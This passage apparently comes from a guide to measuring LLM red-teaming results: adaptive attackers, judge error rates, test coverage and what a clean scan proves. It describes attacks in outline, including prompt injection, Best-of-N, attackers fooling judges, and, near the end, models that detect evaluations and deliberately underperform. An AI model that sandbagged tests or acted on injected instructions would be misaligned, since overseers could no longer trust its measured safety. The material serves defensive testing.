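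Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on three scenarios, with 15 attempts in every run. An attacker that saw its history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs (36%), while the same attacker without its history succeeded in none of 36. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still clear without them (11 against 0).

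This is good evidence that adaptive attackers don't succeed only by trying more often, but the replies may not explain the whole gap. The attacker without history couldn't see the replies or its own earlier attempts, so it may have done worse partly because it repeated itself. The study didn't test an attacker that saw its attempts but not the replies, which would settle this. The test also doesn't show that adaptation beats a well-made static suite, since 15 varied attacks from a library might have scored above zero.

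The benefit also depended on the attacker model. In runs with history, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 11 of 18 and GPT-5.4 in 2 of 18. An adaptive scanner can still find little if its attacker model makes poor use of the target's replies or refuses to write the attacks.

The Capital One experiment on choosing jailbreak tactics also compared methods at equal budgets. Zymet and colleagues tested a method that learns from feedback against random choice on Llama-3-70B. Its aggressive setting produced about five times as many successful attempts as random choice, but those successes covered only about 20% more distinct requests. Its more exploratory setting covered about 50% more distinct requests than random choice. A retailer that wants to know how many kinds of harm its agent allows should therefore compare scanners by the number of distinct goals achieved rather than the number of successful attempts.

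Dimino and colleagues' study has no such group. They could have sent each prompt the model resisted in four new wordings, written without using the model's replies, and compared the results with those of the adaptive conversation. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of Nemotron-3-Nano's rise from 53.3% to 95.9% came from the conversation.

### The cost of adaptive attacks

Few studies publish what their attacks cost. Jain and colleagues did not log API charges, but they estimate that the 945 runs took at least 26,378 model calls, about 110 million tokens and 104 hours of running time. That is about 244 calls, a million tokens and just under an hour per success. At that average of about seven minutes a run, the retailer could test 50 goals once each in five and a half hours, or sooner if it ran several at a time.

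Much of the token count comes from the attacker reprocessing its growing history, so an adaptive attacker and a static suite with equal query budgets don't cost the same. A buyer can compare them on price by working out how many static prompts the cost of the adaptive run would pay for.

The number of queries for each goal also has to suit the target. Half of the search attacker's successes on undefended GPT-5 Mini took 58 queries or more, so a limit of 15 would have missed them. But Nasr and colleagues found that the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, and they suggest that several parallel searches could work better than one long one. For the retailer, four separate runs of 200 queries on each goal would probably work better than one run of 800.

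Reusing successful attacks takes less work than searching for new ones, but attacks found on one model don't always work on another. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each on every target. The replays succeeded 67% of the time on the model where the attacker had found the sequence, but only 12% of the time on the other two models. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

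The retailer's cloud model and open-weight model could differ in the same way. If the retailer runs the adaptive attacker only on its own servers, where calls are cheap, and replays the resulting attacks on the cloud model, a low score may mean only that the attacks were written for a different model. The retailer should reserve part of its budget for a new search for attacks on the cloud model.

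## Can the scores be trusted?

Every success rate depends on the judge. Suppose the retailer's scan collects 1,000 replies and the judge marks 80 of them as successful attacks. The attack success rate by attempt is 8%, but some of the 80 may be refusals, and the judge may have missed successful attacks among the other 920.

These errors are measured by *sensitivity*, the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and *specificity*, the share of failed attacks that it does not flag.

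### How judges make mistakes

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested one in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, with 37 phrases that suggest a refusal, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". A reply with none of them counts as a successful attack. If a customer asks the retailer's agent how to forge a receipt, it might answer, "I won't help with that, but if you've lost your receipt, we can look up the order." This refusal counts as a successful attack because it contains no phrase on the list. The list also includes "Hello!", so a reply that opens with "Hello!" and then explains how to forge the receipt counts as a refusal.

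Phrase lists do especially badly across languages. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks written in languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when keyword matching scored the attacks and 2.7% when a Qwen3 model did. Much of the gap is probably because English phrases can't catch a refusal in another language.

A classifier recognises only the kinds of harm it was trained on. OpenAI's moderation model has no category for misinformation, and in Wan and colleagues' test it missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks. Of those 35, 23 were replies to misinformation requests. The classifier is also given only the reply, not the request. It raised 34 false alarms on replies from one of the tested models, and at least 32 of those replies were refusals. Most of these refusals named the bomb or weapon that the request was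 about.

A language-model judge can read both the request and the reply and apply written criteria, but its verdict depends on its instructions, the cutoff for counting a reply as harmful, and the reply's tone. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3% for the same replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

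Some disagreements are about what counts as a successful attack. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. The model did roughly what the attacker asked, but the result could hardly harm anyone. Whether the attack succeeded depends on whether the tester is measuring compliance or harm, and published work often doesn't specify which. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

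### Rescoring garak's results

In *When Scanners Lie*, researchers at Fujitsu measured how much the judge affects the results of the scanner garak. They ran 25 of the attack categories in version 0.13.2 three times each against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 replies. Two judges then scored the same replies. One was garak's default detectors, most of which are rule-based, and the other was Grok-4.1 with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

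The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

To find out which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, verify the replies in the 22 disputed categories. The default detectors matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The averages hide large differences between categories:

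| Category | Default detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The default detectors did better in the last four rows, though the difference for ANSI Escape is negligible. A rule is a natural choice when a successful attack puts an exact string, such as a canary, in the reply.

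These percentages measure agreement with another model, GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If that rate holds for all the replies, the researcher would agree with Grok-4.1 on between 82 and 96% of them and with the default detectors on between 65 and 79%, depending on how many of GPT-5.2's mistakes each shares. Grok-4.1 still looks better overall, but 200 labels from one person are weak evidence for either range.

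The researchers also replaced the default detectors with Grok-4.1 one category at a time, starting where it helped most. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell to 89.3% after all 22. They used the same verdicts to choose the order and to measure the result, so such a small difference may be due to chance. Cost is a better reason to replace only some detectors, since doing so raised accuracy to 88.6% for an extra $1.66 per scan, while replacing them all cost $5.25.

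### Why studies of judges disagree

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for judges. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests, using five methods, including GCG and PAIR. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, even though the labelling rules counted partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.)

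The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average the judges did only slightly better. For replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing a judge's threshold didn't fix the problem.

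Wan and colleagues used a more typical mix of replies. They attacked two Llama models with GCG and had eight judges score all 1,040 replies. One researcher labelled the same replies and counted 48 successful attacks. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | Missed successes (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
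| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

A buyer would choose Llama 3 as the safer model using the HarmBench classifier but Llama 2 using OpenAI's, although the human labels show little difference between them. Very large differences, however, appear whichever judge is used. When the researchers edited the models to remove their tendency to refuse, success rates were at least 65% with every judge.

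This experiment also suggests why the other two studies reach such different verdicts. All eight judges rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10, so they disagreed on only 112. OpenAI's model was right on 92% of all the replies, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right on 95%. OpenAI's model got at least 73 of the 112 disputed replies wrong. The same judge's accuracy can therefore be 92% or about a third, depending on which replies the researchers include.

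In *When Scanners Lie*, the judges scored every reply in the disputed categories, presumably including many plain refusals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges scored only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy cases. *When Scanners Lie*, from Fujitsu, also used a newer, general-purpose model as the judge and another model as the reference, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested specialised safety judges against human labels. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

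### When two scores can be compared

Suppose the retailer scans two backends and finds attack success rates of 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such results to those of a clinical trial, where the survival rate among the patients estimates the rate in a wider population. An attack success rate similarly estimates how often a defined kind of attack would succeed. The researchers argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions.

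The first condition is *conceptual coherence*, which means the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The comparison of one jailbreak's best result from 392 samples with another's single response also failed it. To meet it, the retailer's two scans need the same goals, definition of success, attacker resources and number of attempts.

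The second condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate measures what it is supposed to. Bad test prompts can make a rate invalid even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study that reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

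An inconsistent judge can break it as well. The score a scan should report, on average, is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In one of the researchers' examples, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge is right on 80% of the replies from each, but the scans report success rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the successes on the first system with a false-alarm rate of 16%, and 90% on the second with a false-alarm rate of 30%. Using the same judge on both systems therefore isn't enough, even if its overall accuracy is equal on each. The tester has to measure the judge's missed successes and false alarms separately for each target and attack method.

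Individual findings don't have to meet these conditions, which apply to comparisons. If the retailer's scan produces one real customer's address and staff confirm where it came from, the leak is real whatever the judge's error rate.

### Correcting a score

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation can be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

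Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Suppose the judge that flagged 80 of the retailer's 1,000 replies has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. In numbers of replies:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Failed attacks | 48 | 917 | 965 |
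| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

About 60% of the flagged replies are false alarms because, as with rare data leaks, there are so few real successes to find.

The correction can also raise a score. *AI Security Leaderboard* compared its automatic judge with 600 human labels and found that the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. With those error rates, an observed attack success rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. The share of jailbreaks missed ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology, so a single correction for all subjects would be wrong for most of them.

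*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This ignores successes the judge missed, and a precision measured in one scan can't be reused in another, because it changes with the share of attacks that succeed. The retailer's judge has a precision of 40% here, but it would have about 95% in a scan where half the attacks succeeded.

The judge's error rates are also estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the retailer measured its judge on 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the interval for the true rate would run from 0 to about 8%. With 1,000 known failures, it would narrow to roughly 1 to 6%. Labelling more successes would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which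 is measured on known failures. The paper's rule for dividing up the labels gives about eight failures for every success here.

The formula breaks down in several situations, including when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this case. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the estimate by ten percentage points.

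The formula can also give an impossible negative rate. If the retailer's judge had flagged only 3% of replies, which is below its 5% false-alarm rate, the formula would give −2.4%. Lee and colleagues set any interval limit that falls below zero to zero. A zero obtained this way doesn't prove the agent is safe, since the judge may have a lower false-alarm rate on this scan than it had in the calibration.

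A score of zero may mean only that the judge missed the failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for agents that carry out transactions over several turns. The judge caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and it flagged nothing in one batch of conversations. If a judge has no false alarms, the formula that corrects for its errors turns an observed rate of 0% into an estimated true rate of 0%, however many failures the judge misses. The paper concludes that a score of zero can't set an upper limit on the true failure rate without separate human labels.

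Finally, Lee and colleagues' method requires the judge to have the same error rates in the scan as in the calibration, although the share of successful attacks can differ. If the judge was calibrated on last month's chat replies, its error rates may be different for replies to a new attack or from a new model, and the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that they often will be.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

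An adaptive attacker can break that last assumption by itself. It keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including the judge's mistakes.

Repetition alone can cause this. If the retailer's agent refuses all 20 attempts at a goal, a judge with 95% specificity and independent errors has a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one as a success. The scan then counts the goal as achieved. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unmodified harmful request, keyword matching counted every request as a success, while the Qwen3 judge counted half. Correcting success rates by goal requires error rates measured over whole runs rather than single replies.

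Best-of-N, an attack built on this kind of repetition, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper also tested a version of GCG that uses the judge's verdict to guide its search. Across several attacks, human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the search went on, so the extra optimisation didn't reliably produce more harmful replies.

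*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a clearer case from Rainbow Teaming, an automated attacker that repeatedly modifies its most promising prompts. Its first version ranked prompts by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply was unsafe. The search found prompts that fooled the classifier instead of the target. The developers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares replies with one another, which was harder to fool.

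An attacker rewarded for replies that resemble refund confirmations could make the retailer's agent look much worse than it is. For example, the attacker might get the agent to write "your refund has been approved" inside a fictional story. Staff might then spend days fixing a weakness that never led to an actual refund, while the attacker stopped looking for one that could.

Keeping the final judge separate from the one that guides the attacker reduces this risk, but two judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges misjudged a reply, the remaining judge usually did too. Narrow attack goals are a better protection. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to inject instructions, and a successful attack typically makes the target print a specific message, such as a notice that the service is unavailable. Two people checked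 200 replies and agreed on all of them, and the GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with them on 196.

### Making scores more reliable

When an attack leaves a record, such as an entry in the payment log, the retailer should check that record and use model judges only for what the agent writes. Nasr and colleagues similarly scored human attackers inside the AgentDojo environment.

People have to label a sample of the remaining replies. Staff could read all 80 flagged replies in an afternoon, which would remove the false alarms. Finding missed successes is harder. If the judge missed only three or four among the 920 replies it passed, a random sample of 100 has about a one in three chance of containing any of them. The retailer can instead test the judge on known successes from earlier scans. These should include some that staff found without the judge's help, because successes the judge already flagged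 would make its sensitivity look too high.

A second judge can help people choose which replies to read. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a person who read only the 112 disputed replies would have found 39 of the 48 successes. The retailer should have people settle the disputes rather than take a majority vote of model judges, because in *When Scanners Lie* a majority of three was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone. People should also read a few of the replies on which both judges agree, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously on wrong answers.

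Scanner developers can help by publishing their judges' error rates. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a file that gives each evaluated detector's precision and recall for successful attacks and for failed ones. The two recall figures are the sensitivity and specificity that the correction needs. A January 2026 example of the file lists 38 evaluated detectors, but some detectors have no scores, and some of the labels come from language models. The retailer can use the published figures to choose a detector, but should measure the error rates again on its own agent's replies before correcting a score.

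Besides the judge's version and cutoff, a scan report should give the judge's exact instructions and define what counts as a successful attack. Without them, a customer who receives an attack success rate of 8% from one vendor and 3% from another can't tell whether the second vendor tested a safer agent or used a judge that counts fewer attacks as successful.

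## What do scans leave untested?

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that a scan sends. If the retailer's scanner never plants text in an email, its report will show no failures from email attacks, even if the agent is vulnerable to them.

### Why the number of attack types isn't coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of attack types, entry points, languages and conditions that a test has exercised. A vendor that advertises 500 attack types gives only the numerator. Nobody knows how many attacks are possible, because people keep inventing new ones and can word each in endless ways. Vendors also count differently, so one might count a role-play prompt in 20 languages as a single attack type and another as 20.

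A scan may also use only a small part of a large attack catalogue. The agent built by Dheekonda and colleagues can combine its attack methods and transforms into over 20,000 pairs, but their case study used only 12 of those pairs, plus three methods without a transform.

The retailer can list the conditions under which its agent might be attacked and measure how many of them its tests cover, even though it can't list every attack.

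| Dimension | Values for the retailer's agent | Covered by last month's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | Prompt injection, jailbreak, toxic output, PII exposure, compliance gap (5) | All except compliance gaps (4) |
| Entry point | Chat, documents, web pages, email, tool results, tool descriptions, memory, other agents (8) | Chat and documents (2) |
| Language | English, Spanish, French, German, Polish, Arabic (6) | English and Spanish (2) |
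| Input type | Text, images, speech (3) | Text (1) |
| Conversation length | One message, 2 to 10 messages, more than 10, several sessions (4) | Up to 10 messages (2) |
| Deployment | Cloud, own servers, hybrid (3) | Cloud and own servers (2) |

These values make 5 × 8 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 8,640 combinations. The scan covered at most 4 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 64 of them, or 0.7%. It covered fewer if some of the values it used were never tested together. For example, the table lists both Spanish and documents as covered, but the scan may have sent Spanish messages only in the chat window and planted only English documents.

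A seventh language would add 1,440 combinations, and trying ten attack methods on each of the original 8,640 would raise the total to 86,400. Some combinations, such as speech in a tool description, can't occur, but most can. Testing each of the 8,640 combinations 300 times would require about 2.6 million attempts. The retailer's server has spare capacity for 30 requests a minute, so the scan would take 60 days even if every attempt needed only one request.

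Software testers often deal with this problem by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. The retailer would need at least 48 combinations, because each of the eight entry points must appear with each of the six languages. These tests would include an Arabic email and an email with an image, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when an email contains an image with Arabic text. The retailer should therefore test more combinations where a failure would do the most harm, such as those that can lead to a refund or reveal an address.

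### Four scanners in 2024

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage of four open-source tools as they stood in late 2024: garak, PyRIT, Giskard (made by the company of the same name) and CyberSecEval, Meta's scanner for insecure or malicious code. The researchers ran all four against the same four models and grouped about 35 attack types into five categories.

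| Scanner | Prompts | Largest category | Jailbreak success rate on GPT-4o | Languages besides English | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 3,947 | Context and continuation (72%) | 55% | No | No |
| CyberSecEval | 1,008 | Code generation (75%) | 49% | No | No |
| PyRIT | 330 | Jailbreak (94%) | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Giskard | 190 | Context and continuation (53%) | 8% | Yes | No |

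In these results, garak's jailbreak success rate against GPT-4o was seven times Giskard's. The scanners used different attacks and judges, and the judges were often wrong, so the rates depend as much on the scanner as on the model.

The number of prompts is also a poor measure of how broadly a tool tests. garak had by far the most, but nearly three-quarters of them were in one category, mainly meant to elicit biased replies about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion. PyRIT had less than a tenth as many prompts but was the only one of the four to test multi-turn attacks, using 20 prompts for them.

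The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. garak has moved from version 0.9 to at least 0.13, and PyRIT has gone from development version 0.2.2 to release 1.2.1, which can connect to complete applications. There seems to be no later test of all four scanners on the same targets, so the table is not enough to base a purchase on today. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, PyRIT still lacked a formal report in June 2026, a gap that Brokman and colleagues had also found.

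### PyRIT and agents

The Alliance assessed how well PyRIT can test agents as well as models. Its ratings for five kinds of test were:

| Test | Support | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks on a model | Full | The tester has to supply an attacker model |
| Misuse of tools | Partial | PyRIT records what the model writes about a tool, not whether it calls the tool |
| Long tasks | Partial | PyRIT has no built-in way to detect gradual changes in behaviour |
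| Tracking an agent's internal state | None | The tester has to connect PyRIT to the agent's own records |
| Several agents working together | None | PyRIT tests one target at a time |

The Cloud Security Alliance puts PyRIT's support at over 95% for core red teaming, 80% for testing how agents respond to prompts and 40% for testing the actions they take. The Alliance doesn't explain how it reached these percentages, so a buyer should treat them as rough judgements.

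PyRIT can check whether the retailer's agent accepts a false claim that a manager approved larger refunds last week. But the tester has to inspect the agent's persistent memory to see whether the agent saved the claim, then start a new session and check the payment log to see whether it acts on the claim for the next customer.

PyRIT also has no official library of attack patterns, according to the Alliance. Two retailers could therefore both report that they "tested with PyRIT" after sending different attacks.

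### Languages, images, speech and long sessions

Some gaps are closing. For example, multilingual scans from Palo Alto Networks check whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will comply with it in another language. The company's documentation mentions German, French, Spanish, Russian, Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. The retailer also serves customers in Polish and Arabic, so it should ask whether the scans cover those languages before relying on the results.

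A text-only scan can't test how the agent handles the photographs of damaged goods that customers send. This matters because Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that text filters can miss harmful requests inside an image. There is even less evidence about speech. Palo Alto Networks' scanner can connect to real-time voice assistants through WebSocket, but that doesn't mean it tests them with spoken attacks. A buyer should ask whether the scanner sends speech, and whether it varies accents and background noise.

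The evidence conflicts on whether safeguards weaken over long conversations. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to single messages doesn't predict resistance over a whole session, because safeguards that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found no such weakening in 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, and the models in the other 11 tended to refuse more firmly as the conversation went on. However, the study ran only one conversation for each pair of model and goal, and none went past ten rounds, so it can't justify leaving long sessions out of a scan.

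Long tasks can also fail without a persuasive attacker. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends tests that fill the model's context window, make tools return errors and interrupt tasks halfway. At the retailer, the payment service might pay a refund but time out before confirming it, and the agent might then pay it again.

Tests of interacting agents should include an agent that an attacker has already compromised. If the supplier's stock agent sends false messages, the tester has to run both agents together, because testing each alone would not show how the retailer's agent responds. The tester also has to record the messages between them and check whether the retailer's agent changes an order or passes the false messages on.

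### What a clean scan means

Suppose the retailer sends 300 attacks, drawn at random from a large collection, and none succeeds. If each attack has a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such scans would come back clean. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts, gives almost the same answer. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

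A 1% failure rate would still produce 10,000 failures in a million attacks from the same collection. Ordinary customer questions would presumably cause far fewer.

| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound | Failures per million that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A small test can easily mislead. The Cloud Security Alliance's test plan for PyRIT proposes that attacks on a well-guarded model should succeed less than 5% of the time, and its example results for tool misuse show no successes in 20 prompts. Even if those results were real, they would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Supporting the 5% claim at that confidence would take at least 59 prompts with no successes.

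Spreading attempts over many conditions weakens the result for each one. If the retailer divides its 300 attempts equally among the 64 combinations it covered, each gets fewer than five. Even five clean attempts would leave an upper bound of 45% for that combination, although the bound for the whole mixture is still 1%.

Suppose the retailer tests its filter and its model separately, 300 times each, with no failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier result that puts the bound for the two defences together at about 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, the same as for 600 clean tests of the complete system. Multiplying the two separate 1% bounds gives 0.01%, but this assumes that an attack that gets past the filter is no more likely than others to work on the model. The earlier result does not need that assumption.

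A clean test can be good evidence that a common failure is absent while providing almost no evidence about a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two possible attack success rates. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds of the higher rate only to 77% of what they were.

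An effective attacker can make a clean result more informative. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. That is about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would if an unsafe system failed on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both systems, its failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, but the retailer can measure its own by running the attacker on a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If the attacker also fails there, its failure on the real agent is weak evidence of safety.

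### Attackers who choose their inputs

The 1% bound assumes that future attacks come from the same collection as the 300 in the test, and that each attack is drawn independently. Three hundred slight variations on one supplier's notice provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks. The bound also assumes that the agent's configuration stays the same and that the judge detects every successful attack.

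A real attacker can deliberately break the first assumption. Suppose one in every 100,000 wordings of the supplier's notice gets the agent to pay. A random sample of 300 would have only a 0.3% chance of including one, so the scan would almost certainly miss them. But an attacker who finds a working notice can use it repeatedly, with a success rate far above 1%. Nasr and colleagues' search attacker beat GPT-5 Mini this way after a fixed message had failed every time.

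The bound is still useful for accidents, such as when an agent mistakes a sentence in a returns policy for an instruction. Nobody chooses those sentences to defeat the agent, so a random sample of real documents can represent them.

### Estimating what a scan did not find

Three methods use what a scan did find to estimate what it missed.

A *discovery curve* plots the number of different weaknesses found against the number of attempts. If the retailer's scan finds 12 weaknesses in its first 1,000 attempts, five more in the next 1,000 and two more in the third 1,000, another 1,000 will probably find few new ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this idea to software testing from ecology, where researchers use the rare species in a sample to estimate how many species they have missed.

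Böhme tested such estimates on six programs with AFL, a tool that generates inputs and adapts them to what it has already found. The estimates improved as AFL sent more inputs, despite this adaptation. This is encouraging for adaptive scanners, but new findings can also level off because the attacker is stuck. An attacker model that can use only ten techniques will stop finding weaknesses once it has tried them all, even if others remain.

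The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new:

chance of a new finding ≈ findings that occurred exactly once ÷ attempts

Testers can estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new weakness by dividing the number of weaknesses seen only once by the number of attempts. If 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed and staff trace them to 15 weaknesses, six of which appeared only once, the chance is about 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6%. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

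The estimate assumes that attempts are independent and drawn from the same source. If an adaptive attacker repeats its successes, fewer findings will occur only once, which can make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how staff group successes. If they treat every wording as a separate weakness, all 40 successes occurred once and the estimate rises to 4%.

Sampling error can also be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case squared error of about 0.6 divided by the number of attempts, or a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 attempts. The error should be much smaller when few findings occurred only once. The estimate also ignores severity, so a harmless oddity counts as much as a stolen refund.

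If the scan finds no failures, the formula gives zero, which isn't a safe upper limit. The retailer can use the rule of three for failures and Good–Turing for the agent's behaviour in general. For example, if 30 tool-call sequences each occurred only once in 1,000 attempts, about 3% of further attempts would produce a sequence that didn't occur in the scan.

The third method forecasts rare behaviour from the riskiest prompts in a test. A prompt that doesn't produce a harmful behaviour on one try may still produce it occasionally if someone sends it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, then extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts.

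A simple example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here three-quarters:

| Number of prompts | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
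|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | About 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | About 1 in 50 |

In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful output. A tester can calculate that directly only if the model's probabilities are available. Otherwise, the tester has to send each prompt many times, which takes much more computation.

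The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, that the ten riskiest test prompts are extreme enough to show the trend, and that attackers don't adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) supports a related approach. The paper divided 7,725 prompts into a test set and a larger "deployment" set, and risks measured on the test set reliably predicted the chance of meeting a high-risk prompt in the deployment set. Both sets came from the same 309 requests and their paraphrases, so the result doesn't show that the forecast would hold for a new kind of request.

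None of these methods can fill the empty parts of the coverage table. If the scan never sent an email, we cannot use a curve drawn from chat messages to estimate how often an injection by email would succeed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it has detected an evaluation, and Kaur cites earlier research in which models that did so deliberately underperformed. The retailer's agent could recognize a scan from the customers' invented names, a supplier email address containing the word "test", or one account asking for 50 improper refunds in an hour. If these clues make the agent more cautious, the scan will overstate its resistance to attack.

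If a model changes its behaviour as soon as it detects a test, all its replies depend on that change. Kaur argues that this limits how much a scan can reveal, however many prompts it sends.

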